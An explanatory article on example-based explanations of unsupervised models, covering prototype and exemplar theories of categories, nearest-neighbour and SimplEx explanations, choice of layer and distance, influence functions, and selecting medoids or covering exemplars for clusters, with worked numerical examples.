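# Explaining the learned categories of unsupervised AI models by example

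## What it means to explain a learned category by examples

Explanation by example describes what a machine-learning model has learned by showing people some of its inputs, such as photographs, words or patient records. It began as a way to justify single predictions, such as a diagnosis, by pointing to similar past cases. Researchers now also apply it to unsupervised models, which learn from data without human labels. "Unsupervised" here includes self-supervised models, which learn by predicting or matching parts of their own input. An unsupervised model treats some inputs as alike and others as different, and the resulting sets are its learned categories. Nobody named these sets in advance, so anyone who wants to know what one contains usually starts by looking at its members.

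### How a model groups inputs without labels

In *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024) trained several variational auto-encoders without labels on MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. A variational auto-encoder is a network with two halves. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called its embedding, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the embedding. Training adjusts both halves until the rebuilt images resemble the originals, while another term in the objective keeps the embeddings close to a distribution called the prior.

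This procedure doesn't refer to sevens, but the network needs to produce nearly the same reconstruction for two sevens in similar handwriting. The easiest way to do that is to give both images nearly the same embedding, so images with similar shapes tend to end up near each other in the embedding space, the space of all embeddings.

Judging whether two embeddings are near each other requires a measure of distance. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. Some researchers prefer cosine distance, which compares only the embeddings' directions, not their lengths. A cluster is a set of inputs whose embeddings lie close together and apart from the rest. The k-means algorithm, for example, starts with a set of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members,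 and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The analyst chooses the number of centres, so the clusters depend on that choice as well as on the model.

Learned categories also depend partly on their designers' assumptions. In the digit experiment, a plain auto-encoder, whose prior is a single bell-shaped cloud, separated the ten digits only weakly. A variant whose prior had 20 or 500 separate centres separated them clearly, again without labels. Even then, the grouping did not quite match the human one, because images of the digit 1 fell into two neighbouring areas. The evidence is a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but does not reliably preserve larger distances, so the two areas may be less separate than they look. With photographs the mismatch can be worse. Zhang and colleagues warn that an unsupervised model may separate blue backgrounds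 from green ones where people would separate deer from horses. A good explanation of such a category has to convey "blue background", even though every example shows a familiar animal.

### Neighbourhoods, clusters and features

Examples can describe the surroundings of one input. For a single handwritten 1, this can mean computing its distance to every other image and showing the five closest. The list depends on the starting image, and being a nearest neighbour is not always mutual. An image in a sparse region may have its five nearest neighbours in a crowded one, where every image has five others closer to it. If the 1s do occupy two areas, the neighbours of a 1 in the first area will mostly come from that area, and a viewer will learn little about the second.

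Explaining a whole cluster requires a different selection of examples. They have to represent hundreds or thousands of members, so they should show the cluster's range, which five nearly identical images would not do.

A learned feature is a quantity that the model computes for every input. It can be one number in the embedding, one unit in an inner layer, or one output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns without labels to represent a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. A feature's category consists of the inputs that give it a high value. These categories overlap, unlike those of k-means, which puts each image in exactly one cluster. For example, a slanted 7 with a crossbar could activate one feature for slant and another for crossbars. Membership also comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how high a value must be for an input to count as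 a member.

### Two accounts of what a category is

Psychologists debated how categories are structured long before anyone looked inside a neural network. An older view, from philosophy, was that a category has necessary and sufficient conditions for membership. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) recounts Wittgenstein's counterexample, the category "game": card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses resemble one another in many overlapping ways but have no obvious property common to all. If no rule defines a category, people may judge a new item by its similarity to something they already have in mind, though psychologists disagree about what that something is.

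Prototype theory holds that a learned category is a summary of its members. In the procedure that Michael Posner and his colleagues developed in the late 1960s, each category began as a pattern of nine dots, the prototype, and the experimenters made its members by shifting the dots at random. According to the summary of Posner and Keele's 1968 paper reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, people can learn to classify such distortions without having seen the prototype. Stephen Reed's 1972 version of the theory assigns a new item to the category with the closest prototype. Eleanor Rosch's studies in the 1970s showed that people find some members of everyday categories better examples than others, which fits the idea that members lie at varying distances from a centre.

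Exemplar theory represents a category by its individual members, or exemplars, without a summary of them. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) proposes that classification judgments depend only on stored exemplars, and that a new item acts as a cue that retrieves similar ones. Robert Nosofsky generalised this model in 1986.

Both accounts have a mathematical form. Write d for distance, and let similarity fall off exponentially as distance grows, at a rate c called the sensitivity. The similarity of a new item x to a category is then:

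- on the prototype account, exp(−c · d(x, mean)), where the mean is the average of the category's members;
- on the exemplar account, the sum of exp(−c · d(x, x_i)) over all stored members x_i.

In either case, the probability of choosing category A is the item's similarity to A divided by the sum of its similarities to A and B. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova, 2020) uses these formulas and adds a weight to each feature to allow for uneven attention.

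The accounts often agree, because an item close to a category's average tends to be close to its members too, but they can disagree. For example, if category A has members at 0 and 4 on a line and category B has members at 3 and 5, the accounts disagree about where a new item at 2 belongs when c = 1.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 0 and 4 | 3 and 5 |
| Mean | 2 | 4 |
| Distance from 2 to the mean | 0 | 2 |
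| Prototype similarity | exp(0) = 1 | exp(−2) = 0.135 |
| Distances from 2 to the members | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Exemplar similarity | exp(−2) + exp(−2) = 0.271 | exp(−1) + exp(−3) = 0.418 |

Under the prototype account, the item belongs to A with a probability of about 88%, but under the exemplar account it belongs to B with a probability of about 61%. The exemplar account favors B at every positive sensitivity c, because B's summed similarity is cosh(c) times A's, and cosh(c) is greater than 1 whenever c is positive. Similarity falls exponentially with distance, so one close member and one distant member together contribute more than two members at middling distance. The context theory predicted this effect in people, and its first experiments supported the prediction.

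This case also shows why examples can be an awkward way to explain a category centred on an average. The new item sits on A's mean, so on the prototype account no item could fit A better. But A's two members are both at distance 2 from it, and the nearest actual input, at position 3, belongs to B. Someone who saw only that input would guess the wrong category.

The evidence from people is mixed. Bowman and colleagues taught 29 participants two species of cartoon animal. Every training animal differed from its species' prototype in two of eight features. Accuracy fell steadily with distance from the prototype, as the prototype model predicts. During learning, however, participants scored 83% on the animals they had studied and 77% on new animals equally far from the prototype, a gap the prototype model cannot account for. By the final test the gap was no longer statistically significant, and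 the prototype model was the better fit for 66% of participants.

Comparisons between prototype and exemplar models can depend on a few odd items. Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, re-examined an experiment with made-up words, in which "gafuzi" might be the prototype of one category and "livamo" of the other. The exception "livazo" belonged with "gafuzi", though it differs from "livamo" by only one letter. A prototype model must misclassify "livazo", but an exemplar model can classify it correctly if its sensitivity is high enough. They found that these exceptions accounted for most of the changing difference in fit between the two models. People may therefore have only been forgetting the exceptions when earlier researchers thought they were switching from exemplars to prototypes.

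The same embeddings from an unsupervised model can be used to represent a category by its average or by its individual members. K-means takes the first approach and assigns each input to the category with the nearest average, while a nearest-neighbour method compares the input with individual members. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (2020) puts both approaches in one framework and applies them to the features that deep networks compute from photographs.

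### A word with several meanings

Machine-learning papers often use "prototype" for something a psychologist would call an exemplar. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, define prototypes as samples representative of a dataset or a class, and their survey covers only samples taken from the training data. Zubek and Kuncheva describe a wider usage, in which "prototype selection" picks actual data points and "prototype generation" constructs new ones, which may be physically impossible. The prototypes in the digit experiment were artificial images that started as random values, were learned along with the rest of the model, and ended up looking like blurred digits. They were neither averages in the psychological sense nor selected samples.

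A picture labelled "prototype" in an explanation may show a real input, an average of many inputs, or a synthetic image. It is safer to use "prototype" only for a summary of a group and "representative member" for a real input chosen to stand for the group.

### From case-based reasoning to neighbour lists

Explaining a computer's answer with examples comes from systems that used examples to reach their answers. Roger Schank and his students introduced case-based reasoning, and several such systems, including Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, appeared in the early 1980s, according to *When Collective Knowledge Meets Crowd Knowledge in a Smart City*. A typical system retrieves a similar past case, reuses its solution, revises it to fit the new problem, and retains the result for next time. It can explain its answer by showing the case it retrieved.

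A neural network does not retrieve past cases to make a prediction, but Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, found a way to explain its predictions by showing similar cases. They used the trained model to measure distance and looked up the training cases closest to the one being explained. They had medicine in mind, where practitioners already rely on past cases. In the version Poché and colleagues describe, the case being explained and a training case are each passed through the network, and the distance between them is the Euclidean distance between their activity in the last hidden layer. The choice of examples therefore depends on how the model represents the cases. Two scans may differ greatly pixel by pixel and still produce almost the same internal activity, so from a distance between raw pixels the viewer would learn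 about the data but hardly anything about the network.

Nugent and Cunningham (2005) continued in this direction in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*. They had become warier of the basic method by the time of *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009), where they report that simply supplying the nearest neighbour has shortcomings and that cases should be chosen for how useful they are as explanations.

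Word embeddings extended the method to models trained without labels. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, learns to predict the words that surround a given word in running text. To see what it had learned, its developers listed the nearest neighbours of selected words in the embedding space. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, treats these lists as the same kind of explanation that Caruana had proposed. The procedure is the same, but the neighbours are used differently. When a network classifies a tumour as malignant and the similar tumours turn out to have been benign, the viewer has reason to doubt the prediction. With a word's neighbour list, there is no prediction to assess and no right answer to check against, so the reader has to decide what category the neighbours represent. If a city's name has other cities for neighbours, the category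 might be cities in general, cities in one country, or cities that newspapers write about in the same phrases.

### Examples as a display and as a mechanism

The claim that examples help a person understand a category is easily confused with the claim that the model itself works by comparing an input with examples. The second claim is true by design for case-based reasoning systems, but false for most of the models that people now explain by example.

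Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a trained model without revealing how it works. He classes explanation by example as post-hoc and compares it to a doctor citing case studies to support a treatment. The doctor may have chosen the treatment in some other way. He also warns that people who tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy an audience can end up with explanations that are plausible but misleading.

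Dodge (2022), in *Position*, goes further and conjectures that explaining a classifier by similar cases is a bad idea unless the classifier is a nearest-neighbour method or something close to one. In his view, such an explanation implies a structure that other classifiers do not have, and the examples sometimes contradict the decision they are supposed to support. In an earlier study of predictions about reoffending, he and his colleagues found that for 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the label that the classifier predicted.

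That objection applies less directly to an unsupervised encoder, which has no predicted label to contradict. A list of the nearest embeddings correctly reports distances in the space that the encoder produced. The list misleads only if a reader takes it to mean that the model placed a new image by comparing it with the listed images. The encoder computes the new image's embedding from its learned weights, without looking up any stored image.

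Some systems use examples in only part of their computation. Zhang and colleagues also classified digits by finding the nearest labelled neighbours of each embedding. The examples determined the classification in that final step, but the encoder computed the embeddings without referring to any examples. Their artificial prototypes helped shape the embedding space during training, because the objective favoured embeddings close to those of the prototypes, but the trained encoder does not use them to embed a new image.

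People can misunderstand even a true account of the mechanism. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A viewer may conclude that the colour makes them similar when the model relies on the shape. That mistake is just as easy to make about a nearest-neighbour classifier, even though its decision is actually based on the examples.

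## Explaining one input by the examples closest to it

To list the nearest neighbours of an input, the analyst chooses which layer of the network to read the embedding from, a measure of distance, a pool of examples to search, and the number of examples to show, usually called k. A program then embeds the input and every example in the pool, sorts the examples by distance, and displays the k closest. The analyst's choices do not change the model, but they can change the list completely, so a neighbour list is hard to interpret without knowing what they were.

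### Choosing the layer

Many self-supervised image models have two obvious places to read the embedding from. During training, such a model receives two altered versions of the same photograph, such as two crops, and learns to give them similar embeddings. In *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective*, De Plaen, Jha and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design, in which a large backbone does most of the processing and a small projection head turns the backbone's output into the representation used to compute the loss. To evaluate the trained model, however, they train a linear classifier on the backbone's output.

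Training acts directly on distances in the head, which is a reason to look for neighbours there, but the backbone is the part people keep and use. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, chose the backbone when they studied SimCLR, a well-known model of this type. They explained the backbone's 512 output numbers rather than the head's 128. The two layers can give predictably different neighbours. If training recolours the photographs at random, for example, the loss favours discarding colour in the head, but the backbone can still retain it. Neighbours at the backbone may then share a colour that neighbours at the head do not. An explanation of a particular search engine or cluster analysis should therefore use the same layer as that system.

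The closest examples can also be found at several layers. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, compared a new input with the training data at each layer of a labelled classifier, to check that the training data supported every stage of the computation and not only the final answer. An unsupervised encoder has no final answer, but lists of the closest examples from successive layers can still show the depth at which the model begins to represent two inputs similarly.

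In their 2023 survey, Poché and colleagues describe some alternatives that use the model but not a layer's activity. One weights the input features by their importance to the model. Another, by Kenny and Keane, computes a saliency map for each input, which marks the parts that mattered to the model, and then looks for inputs with similar maps. At the time of the survey, it was unclear whether any of these approaches was better than the others.

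### Choosing the distance

Euclidean and cosine distance can give different nearest examples when embeddings differ in length. For an input at (1, 1), a candidate at (1, 0.5) is closer in Euclidean distance than one at (5, 5), at 0.5 against 5.66. But the candidate at (5, 5) is closer in cosine distance, because it points in exactly the same direction as the input.

If every embedding has length 1, Euclidean distance and cosine distance put the examples in the same order, as Bouhsine (2026) points out in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*. The squared Euclidean distance between x and y is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y, which for unit lengths equals 2 − 2cos(x, y), or twice the cosine distance. So the choice between the two measures depends on whether the length of an embedding means anything.

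In self-supervised models, the length of an embedding often carries information about the input, even when the loss ignores length. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) shows why. When the loss depends only on cosine similarity, its gradient is at right angles to the embedding, and a step in that direction makes the embedding longer. Inputs that resemble many training examples receive more of these steps, so they tend to end up with longer embeddings. The team trained two models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Embeddings of new photographs from the same collection were slightly shorter than those of the training photographs, and embeddings from a different collection, CIFAR-100, were much shorter. Within a data set, a nearest-neighbour classifier was right more often about photographs with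 longer embeddings, and human labellers agreed more about them.

Cosine distance discards this information because it ignores the embedding's length. The embedding of a photograph unlike anything in the training data still points in some direction, and the examples closest to that direction may look like a confident answer. A sensible approach for such a model would be to rank by cosine distance and print the embedding's length next to the list, as a warning when it is unusually short.

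A more serious objection is that the angles may be arbitrary. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied a simple recommender system that predicts whether a user will choose an item from the dot product of their embeddings. Two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, all the dot products and predictions stay the same. But the items move to (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity becomes 0.8.

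One of the two common training objectives that Steck and colleagues analysed penalises only the product of the user and item embeddings, so both versions score equally well under it. In the extreme case where there are as many dimensions as items, one permitted rescaling makes every item completely dissimilar to every other item. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, the similarities between items varied greatly with the choice of rescaling. The other objective penalises the user and item embeddings separately and allows only one set of cosine similarities, but whether those values are useful remains an open question. Steck and colleagues analysed only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar problems, perhaps worse ones, but did not test any.

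Switching to Euclidean distance doesn't solve the problem, because stretching a coordinate changes Euclidean distances too. Bouhsine instead relies on the training objective, since SimCLR and similar models compute their loss from embeddings of length 1, and an arbitrary stretch would break that constraint. (Bouhsine's proof overlooks the possibility that changes in different coordinates cancel out, but they cannot cancel for every embedding at once if the embeddings point in enough different directions.) Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 after training doesn't undo a stretch, because the stretch has already changed the angles between them. In the example above, the two items still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 after rescaling. The practical rule is to use the same distance measure as the training objective, if it has one.

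In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders and scored each measure by how closely its ranking of sentence pairs matched human labels. Ten of the encoders spread their variation evenly over many dimensions, and for these no alternative was noticeably better than cosine. In the other nine, a few directions held much of the variation, and the best alternative raised the rank correlation with the labels by 0.055 on average. The best measures stopped a few large coordinates from dominating, for example by comparing the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine improved and most of the advantage disappeared.

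Agreement with human labels is enough to choose a similarity measure for a search engine, but an explanation also has to be faithful to the model. A dominant direction may get in the way of finding similar sentences, but it is still part of how the encoder places its inputs. A measure that reduces the direction's influence could produce a more sensible list by hiding something the model does. If the lists with and without this adjustment differ a lot, both are worth showing.

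### Choosing the pool and the number of examples

Training examples are the natural place to look for the data that shaped an embedding, and methods that estimate the effect of a training example can't use anything else. But SimCLR's loss pushes apart the embeddings of different photographs in the same batch, even when they show the same kind of thing, so the distance between two training photographs may partly reflect how often training pushed that pair apart. Held-out examples haven't been through this process, so they show more clearly how the encoder groups inputs in general. They are also often the only option when the developer has not released the training data.

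A held-out pool may contain nothing close to the input. Poché and colleagues note that examples retrieved from a sparse region can be so far away that their relevance is doubtful. The program still returns k examples, so the viewer also needs to see their distances from the input.

The size of the pool matters for the same reason. Comparing an input with every example in a large training set is slow, so researchers sometimes use a sample, though fast search methods exist. Crabbé and van der Schaar scored 1,000 examples per data set. If those examples are a random sample of the 60,000 training digits in MNIST, the nearest one is on average about the sixtieth nearest in the full set. That may be close enough to identify the digit, but probably not to show what the encoder does with an unusual pen stroke.

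If k is 1, the explanation can depend entirely on which examples the pool happens to contain. A larger k makes it easier to see what the examples have in common, but it also includes examples farther from the input. Where a narrow category sits inside a wider one, the list can then end up showing the wider category instead of the narrow one.

Small differences in distance can also make the order of the examples unreliable. Lopez Fune (2026) explains in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* that if two random points have independent coordinates, the variation in their distance, relative to its average, shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions. Going from 4 dimensions to 512 cuts it by a factor of about 11. The nearest and second-nearest examples then have almost the same score, and a slight change to the input can swap them.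 His experiments used sets of 500 synthetic points, with no trained encoder. Real embeddings should suffer less, because training usually makes coordinates depend on each other and gathers inputs into groups. A simple test is to alter the input in a way that shouldn't matter, such as shifting a photograph by one pixel, and see whether the same examples come back. Even if they do, some may be hubs, inputs that turn up in unusually many lists.

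Showing which parts of the input most influenced the encoder's output also helps, since viewers can be wrong about which shared property brought the examples together. Crabbé and van der Schaar do this without labels. They compute the dot product f(x)·f(x̃) between the embedding of the input x and the embedding of any altered version x̃, and an ordinary saliency method can then score how much each pixel contributes to it. In their tests, masking the highest-scoring pixels moved the embedding much further than masking random ones. These scores concern only the input itself, however. To find which pixels make it resemble a particular neighbour, one would replace f(x) in the dot product with the neighbour's embedding.

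### Neighbours and mixtures

So far every example on the list has counted equally or by rank. Crabbé and van der Schaar treat the choice of examples as an attempt to rebuild the input's embedding out of the embeddings in the pool, which gives each example a weight. In their version of deep k-nearest neighbours, the weight of example n is

- wₙ = κ(f(xₙ), f(x)) if xₙ is among the k nearest neighbours of x, and 0 otherwise,

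where κ is a function that measures closeness. In their experiments they used one divided by the distance, and gave every example in the pool a weight, so that the ranking by weight was simply the ranking by distance.

SimplEx, which Crabbé and three colleagues introduced in 2021, chooses the weights by solving for the best mixture:

- minimise ‖f(x) − Σₙ wₙ f(xₙ)‖, with every wₙ at least 0 and all the weights adding up to 1.

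The two methods can select different examples. Suppose the input's embedding is (1, 0.5) and the pool contains a at (0, 0), b at (2, 0) and c at (0, 2).

| | a | b | c | Resulting mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the input | 1.118 | 1.118 | 1.803 | |
| Two nearest, equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| All three, shares by inverse distance | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 | (0.76, 0.47) |
| SimplEx | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | (1, 0.5) |

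A list of the two nearest neighbours leaves out c, the only example with a nonzero second coordinate. If that coordinate stood for a crossbar on a handwritten 7, the viewer would see two sevens without crossbars and could not tell that the encoder had detected one in the input. SimplEx includes c and rebuilds the embedding exactly. It also shows that a and b contribute different amounts, although they are equally near.

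Another advantage of SimplEx is that arbitrary scaling doesn't change its exact weights. Multiplying the second coordinate of all four points by 10 takes c from 1.6 to 2.9 times as far from the input as a, but the weights stay at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The same holds for any stretch or rotation that leaves the examples in a triangle, as long as the input lies inside it. An input outside the triangle has no exact mixture. For an input at (1, −0.5), SimplEx's best approximation is an equal mixture of a and b, which misses by 0.5. A display should report that error along with the examples.

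SimplEx's weakness is that a larger pool usually allows many exact mixtures. Add a fourth example, d, at (2, 2). The old weights still work, but so do 0.5 for a, 0.25 for b, none for c and 0.25 for d. Whether the viewer sees c or d now depends on how the program searches for a solution. With 1,000 examples and an embedding of four numbers, as in one of Crabbé and van der Schaar's encoders, an input surrounded by examples has infinitely many exact mixtures. Their program starts from equal weights and adjusts them step by step until it reaches one of these mixtures, which is no better justified than the others. A person can also misread the weights. A weight of 0.25 describes how to rebuild a list of numbers, and an example that is nothing like the input can receive that weight.

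### Estimating the effect of a training example

Neighbours and mixtures describe where the trained encoder puts an input. Influence methods relate that result to training by estimating what would have changed without a particular training example. Let L(x, θ) be the loss on input x for a model with parameters θ. Let θ* be the parameters after training on all N examples, and θ₋ₙ the parameters after training without example n. Removing example n changes the loss on x by L(x, θ₋ₙ) − L(x, θ*). A positive value means that including the example lowered the loss on x, and a negative value means that including it raised the loss.

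Retraining the model once for every example would cost far too much, so two approximations are common. Koh and Liang's influence functions, from 2017, use the finished model:

- (1/N) · ∇L(x, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xₙ, θ*)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which gives the direction in the parameters that raises the loss fastest, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, uses copies of the model saved at several points during training:

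- Σₜ ηₜ · ∇L(x, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(xₙ, θₜ)

where ηₜ is the learning rate at checkpoint t. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that reduces the loss on xₙ also reduces the loss on x.

A model with a single parameter, θ, shows what the first formula estimates. Its loss is (x − θ)², and its training inputs are 1, 2 and 6. The best θ is their average, 3, and the loss on a new input at 5 is 4. Without the 6, θ would be 1.5 and the loss would be 12.25, so removing the 6 raises the loss by 8.25. The influence function gives (1/3) × (−4) × (1/2) × (−6) = 4. This estimate has the right sign but is only about half the true size, because the formula assumes that removing one example is a small change, and here doing so removes a third of the data. Removing the 1 would lower the loss by 3, and the formula estimates a drop of 2.67.

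Without labels, the loss has to be the one that trained the encoder. For an auto-encoder this is the reconstruction error, which depends on the decoder as well. That creates a problem, because people commonly discard the decoder after training and keep only the encoder. A training example might get a high score because it taught the decoder to draw a certain curve, even if it had no effect on any embedding. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore take the gradients only with respect to the encoder's parameters, θᵣ, and treat the rest as fixed:

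- (1/N) · ∇L(x, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xₙ, θ*), with ∇ and H restricted to θᵣ.

The same restriction works for TracIn. It removes the decoder's share of the change in loss, but the loss is still computed from the decoder's output. The score therefore measures how an example affected reconstruction through the encoder, not how far it moved the embedding. If an example moved the embedding in a direction that barely affects the decoder's output, its score would be close to zero. Crabbé and van der Schaar also point out that rotating the embedding space leaves neighbours and mixtures unchanged, but they cannot guarantee this for influence scores.

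In 2021, Kong and Chaudhuri adapted TracIn to the variational auto-encoder, an unsupervised model. TracIn suits this model because both parts of its loss, the reconstruction error and the prior term, are defined for one input at a time. Crabbé and van der Schaar later gave a method for any encoder whose training loss is defined this way.

Contrastive models such as SimCLR don't have it. Their loss for a photograph xᵢ and its altered copy xᵢ′ is

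- −log [ exp(s(xᵢ, xᵢ′)) / Σₖ exp(s(xᵢ, xₖ)) ],

where s is the cosine similarity and the sum runs over other photographs in the same batch. Removing a photograph from the training set deletes its own loss, but it also deletes a term from the sum for every photograph that ever shared a batch with it. The formulas above require a quantity L(xₙ, θ) that belongs to example n alone, and here there isn't one. An analyst could fix a batch and compute a score within it, but the score would depend on which other photographs happened to be there. In 2022 Crabbé and van der Schaar saw no obvious way round this and left it for future work. Nearest neighbours and SimplEx need only the embeddings, so they apply to contrastive models without any changes.

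### How far the examples depend on the encoder

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested these methods on three encoders, all trained without labels. One came from an auto-encoder that learned to remove noise from MNIST digits and represented each digit by four numbers. Another came from an auto-encoder for sequences, trained on ECG5000, a set of 5,000 recorded heartbeats. The last was SimCLR's backbone, trained on CIFAR-10. For each encoder, they scored 1,000 training examples against each of 1,000 test inputs. They then used the labels to check how often the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring examples had the same label as the test input.

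With every method, the highest-scoring examples shared the test input's label much more often. Nearest neighbours and SimplEx usually did better than the influence methods, which could not be applied to SimCLR. This ranking is somewhat uncertain, because limited computing power meant cutting short the estimate of H⁻¹ and computing influence functions on smaller subsets. Heartbeats are also more likely than images to share a label by chance, because they have only two labels, normal and abnormal. Since 2,919 of the 5,000 heartbeats are normal, two picked at random share a label about 51% of the time, compared with about 10% for two digits.

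The check shows that the scores are related to categories people care about, but not that they reflect the encoder's own grouping. If an encoder sorted photographs by background, a perfectly accurate list of neighbours would do badly on this check, and a list from a different encoder with a more sensible grouping would do better.

In their other experiment, which bears more directly on the encoder, they trained auto-encoders on MNIST for three tasks: plain reconstruction, removing noise, and filling in missing pixels. For comparison, they also trained a classifier with labels and took the embeddings from its second-to-last layer. The encoders had the same architecture and learned from the same digits, but the correlations between the scores from different auto-encoders were only .10 to .12, and those between an auto-encoder and the classifier were .06 to .07. If the neighbours mainly reflected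 the data, the scores should have been similar across encoders. Saliency maps from the same encoders agreed better, at .31 to .44.

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that encoders trained for different tasks are not interchangeable. They also suggest that the classifier stands apart because it groups digits by a label that was not used to train the auto-encoders. This second claim is weaker, because the gap between the two groups' correlations is only .03 to .06 and the correlations varied from run to run with standard deviations of up to .04.

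Even the low correlations among the auto-encoders may have more than one cause. The scores were inverse distances, so an example at distance 0.01 scores 100 times as high as one at distance 1, and a few near-duplicates can dominate the result. The encoder also ends in a linear layer and the decoder begins with one. The decoder can therefore undo any stretching of the embedding space, much as the users' embeddings could in the recommender system, and only a very small penalty on the weights favours one scaling over another. Two auto-encoders could store the same information about every digit but differ in which digits they place closest together. Separating this from the effect of the task would require training two encoders on the same task from different random starting points and comparing their scores. The published table compares only encoders trained on different tasks.

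## Choosing a few members to represent a whole group

A learned category can have thousands of members, but a viewer can study perhaps ten of them. Selection methods differ in what they try to preserve about the category. To compare them, suppose an encoder has put eight handwritten sevens in one cluster, and their embeddings lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12. The first five are plain sevens, and the last three have a crossbar.

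### The most central member

The medoid is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Here 3 and 4 tie, each with a total of 31. The average of the eight positions, 5.375, falls in the gap between the plain and the crossed sevens, where there is no input to show. A medoid is always a real input, and it also resists outliers. If the seven at 12 moved to 1,000, the average would rise to about 129, but 3 and 4 would still be the medoids.

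One medoid can't show variety, and here the viewer would see a plain seven and learn nothing about crossbars. The k-medoids method therefore picks several members, z₁ to zₘ, so as to

- minimise Σᵢ minⱼ d(xᵢ, zⱼ),

which is the total distance from every member to its nearest representative. With two representatives the best choice is 2 and 11, with a total of 8.

Because the method adds up distances over all members, it can neglect a rare variant. Suppose one more representative could either bring 1,000 ordinary members closer by 0.1 each or exactly match nine members of a rare variant, each now at distance 10. The first option reduces the total distance by 100 and the second by only 90, so the method picks the first and the viewer never sees the variant. The result therefore depends on how often each variant occurs in the example pool, which becomes a serious problem when one category contains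 others.

### Covering every member

In *Explainable Clustering via Exemplars*, Davidson, Livanos and colleagues (2022) count an exemplar as explaining every input within a fixed distance ε of it. They choose a set of exemplars that covers the cluster, meaning that each member is explained by at least one of them. Their example is a cluster of photographs of Jacques Chirac, who looked very different as prime minister in his forties and as president after 60. A single central photograph would show at most one of these faces, but a cover with a small enough ε has to include both.

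At ε = 1, three exemplars cover the eight sevens. The seven at 1 explains those at 0, 1 and 2, the seven at 4 explains those at 3 and 4, and the seven at 11 explains those at 10, 11 and 12. Two exemplars are too few, because no input explains more than three of the eight. At ε = 2, two exemplars are enough, for example the sevens at 2 and 11.

The smallest cover is easy to find when the inputs lie on a line. A program can take the leftmost unexplained input, choose the farthest input within ε to its right as an exemplar, and repeat. Inputs in a plane have no such order to follow, and Davidson and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a single cluster. No known algorithm therefore solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of inputs, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

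Their proof uses discs of equal radius r drawn on a plane. Two discs touch or overlap when their centres are at most 2r apart. Finding the fewest discs such that every other disc touches or overlaps one of them is NP-hard. If we place an input at the centre of each disc and set ε to 2r, the smallest set of exemplars gives those discs. A fast method for finding the smallest set of exemplars would therefore solve the disc problem too.

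In practice they use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the input that explains the most members still unexplained. On the eight sevens at ε = 1, the first choice is a tie, because 1, 2, 3 and 11 each explain three inputs. If the algorithm starts with 2, that exemplar explains 1, 2 and 3 but leaves 0 and 4 unexplained. The algorithm then adds 11 and needs separate exemplars for 0 and 4, for a total of four. If it starts with 1, it finishes with three.

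For n inputs, the greedy algorithm picks at most about ln n + 1 times the smallest possible number of exemplars. With 10,000 inputs, that is roughly ten times the minimum in the worst case. Another method can guarantee a result within any chosen percentage of the minimum, but its running time includes a factor of n⁴ even when the allowed excess is 50%, and Davidson and colleagues reject it as impractical.

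Their full program forms the clusters as well as explaining them:

1. It divides the data into k blocks, using an algorithm by Gonzalez that tries to keep the largest distance within any block small.
2. It chooses exemplars for the whole data set greedily.
3. It leaves each exemplar in its block and assigns every other input to a cluster that contains an exemplar for it.

The resulting clusters have a diameter (the largest distance between two members) of at most 2(D* + ε), where D* is the smallest diameter that any division into k clusters could achieve. Gonzalez's algorithm guarantees blocks with a diameter of at most 2D*. Two inputs that join the same cluster in step 3 can each lie up to ε from their exemplars, which adds at most 2ε.

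Step 3 can change the groups, which is a problem when explaining an existing model. Suppose we ask for two clusters of sevens and set ε to 8. The input at 4 now explains all the others, so the program moves the three crossed sevens into that input's cluster and leaves the other cluster empty. To explain an existing model's clusters, an analyst should keep those clusters fixed and run only the greedy search, once inside each cluster.

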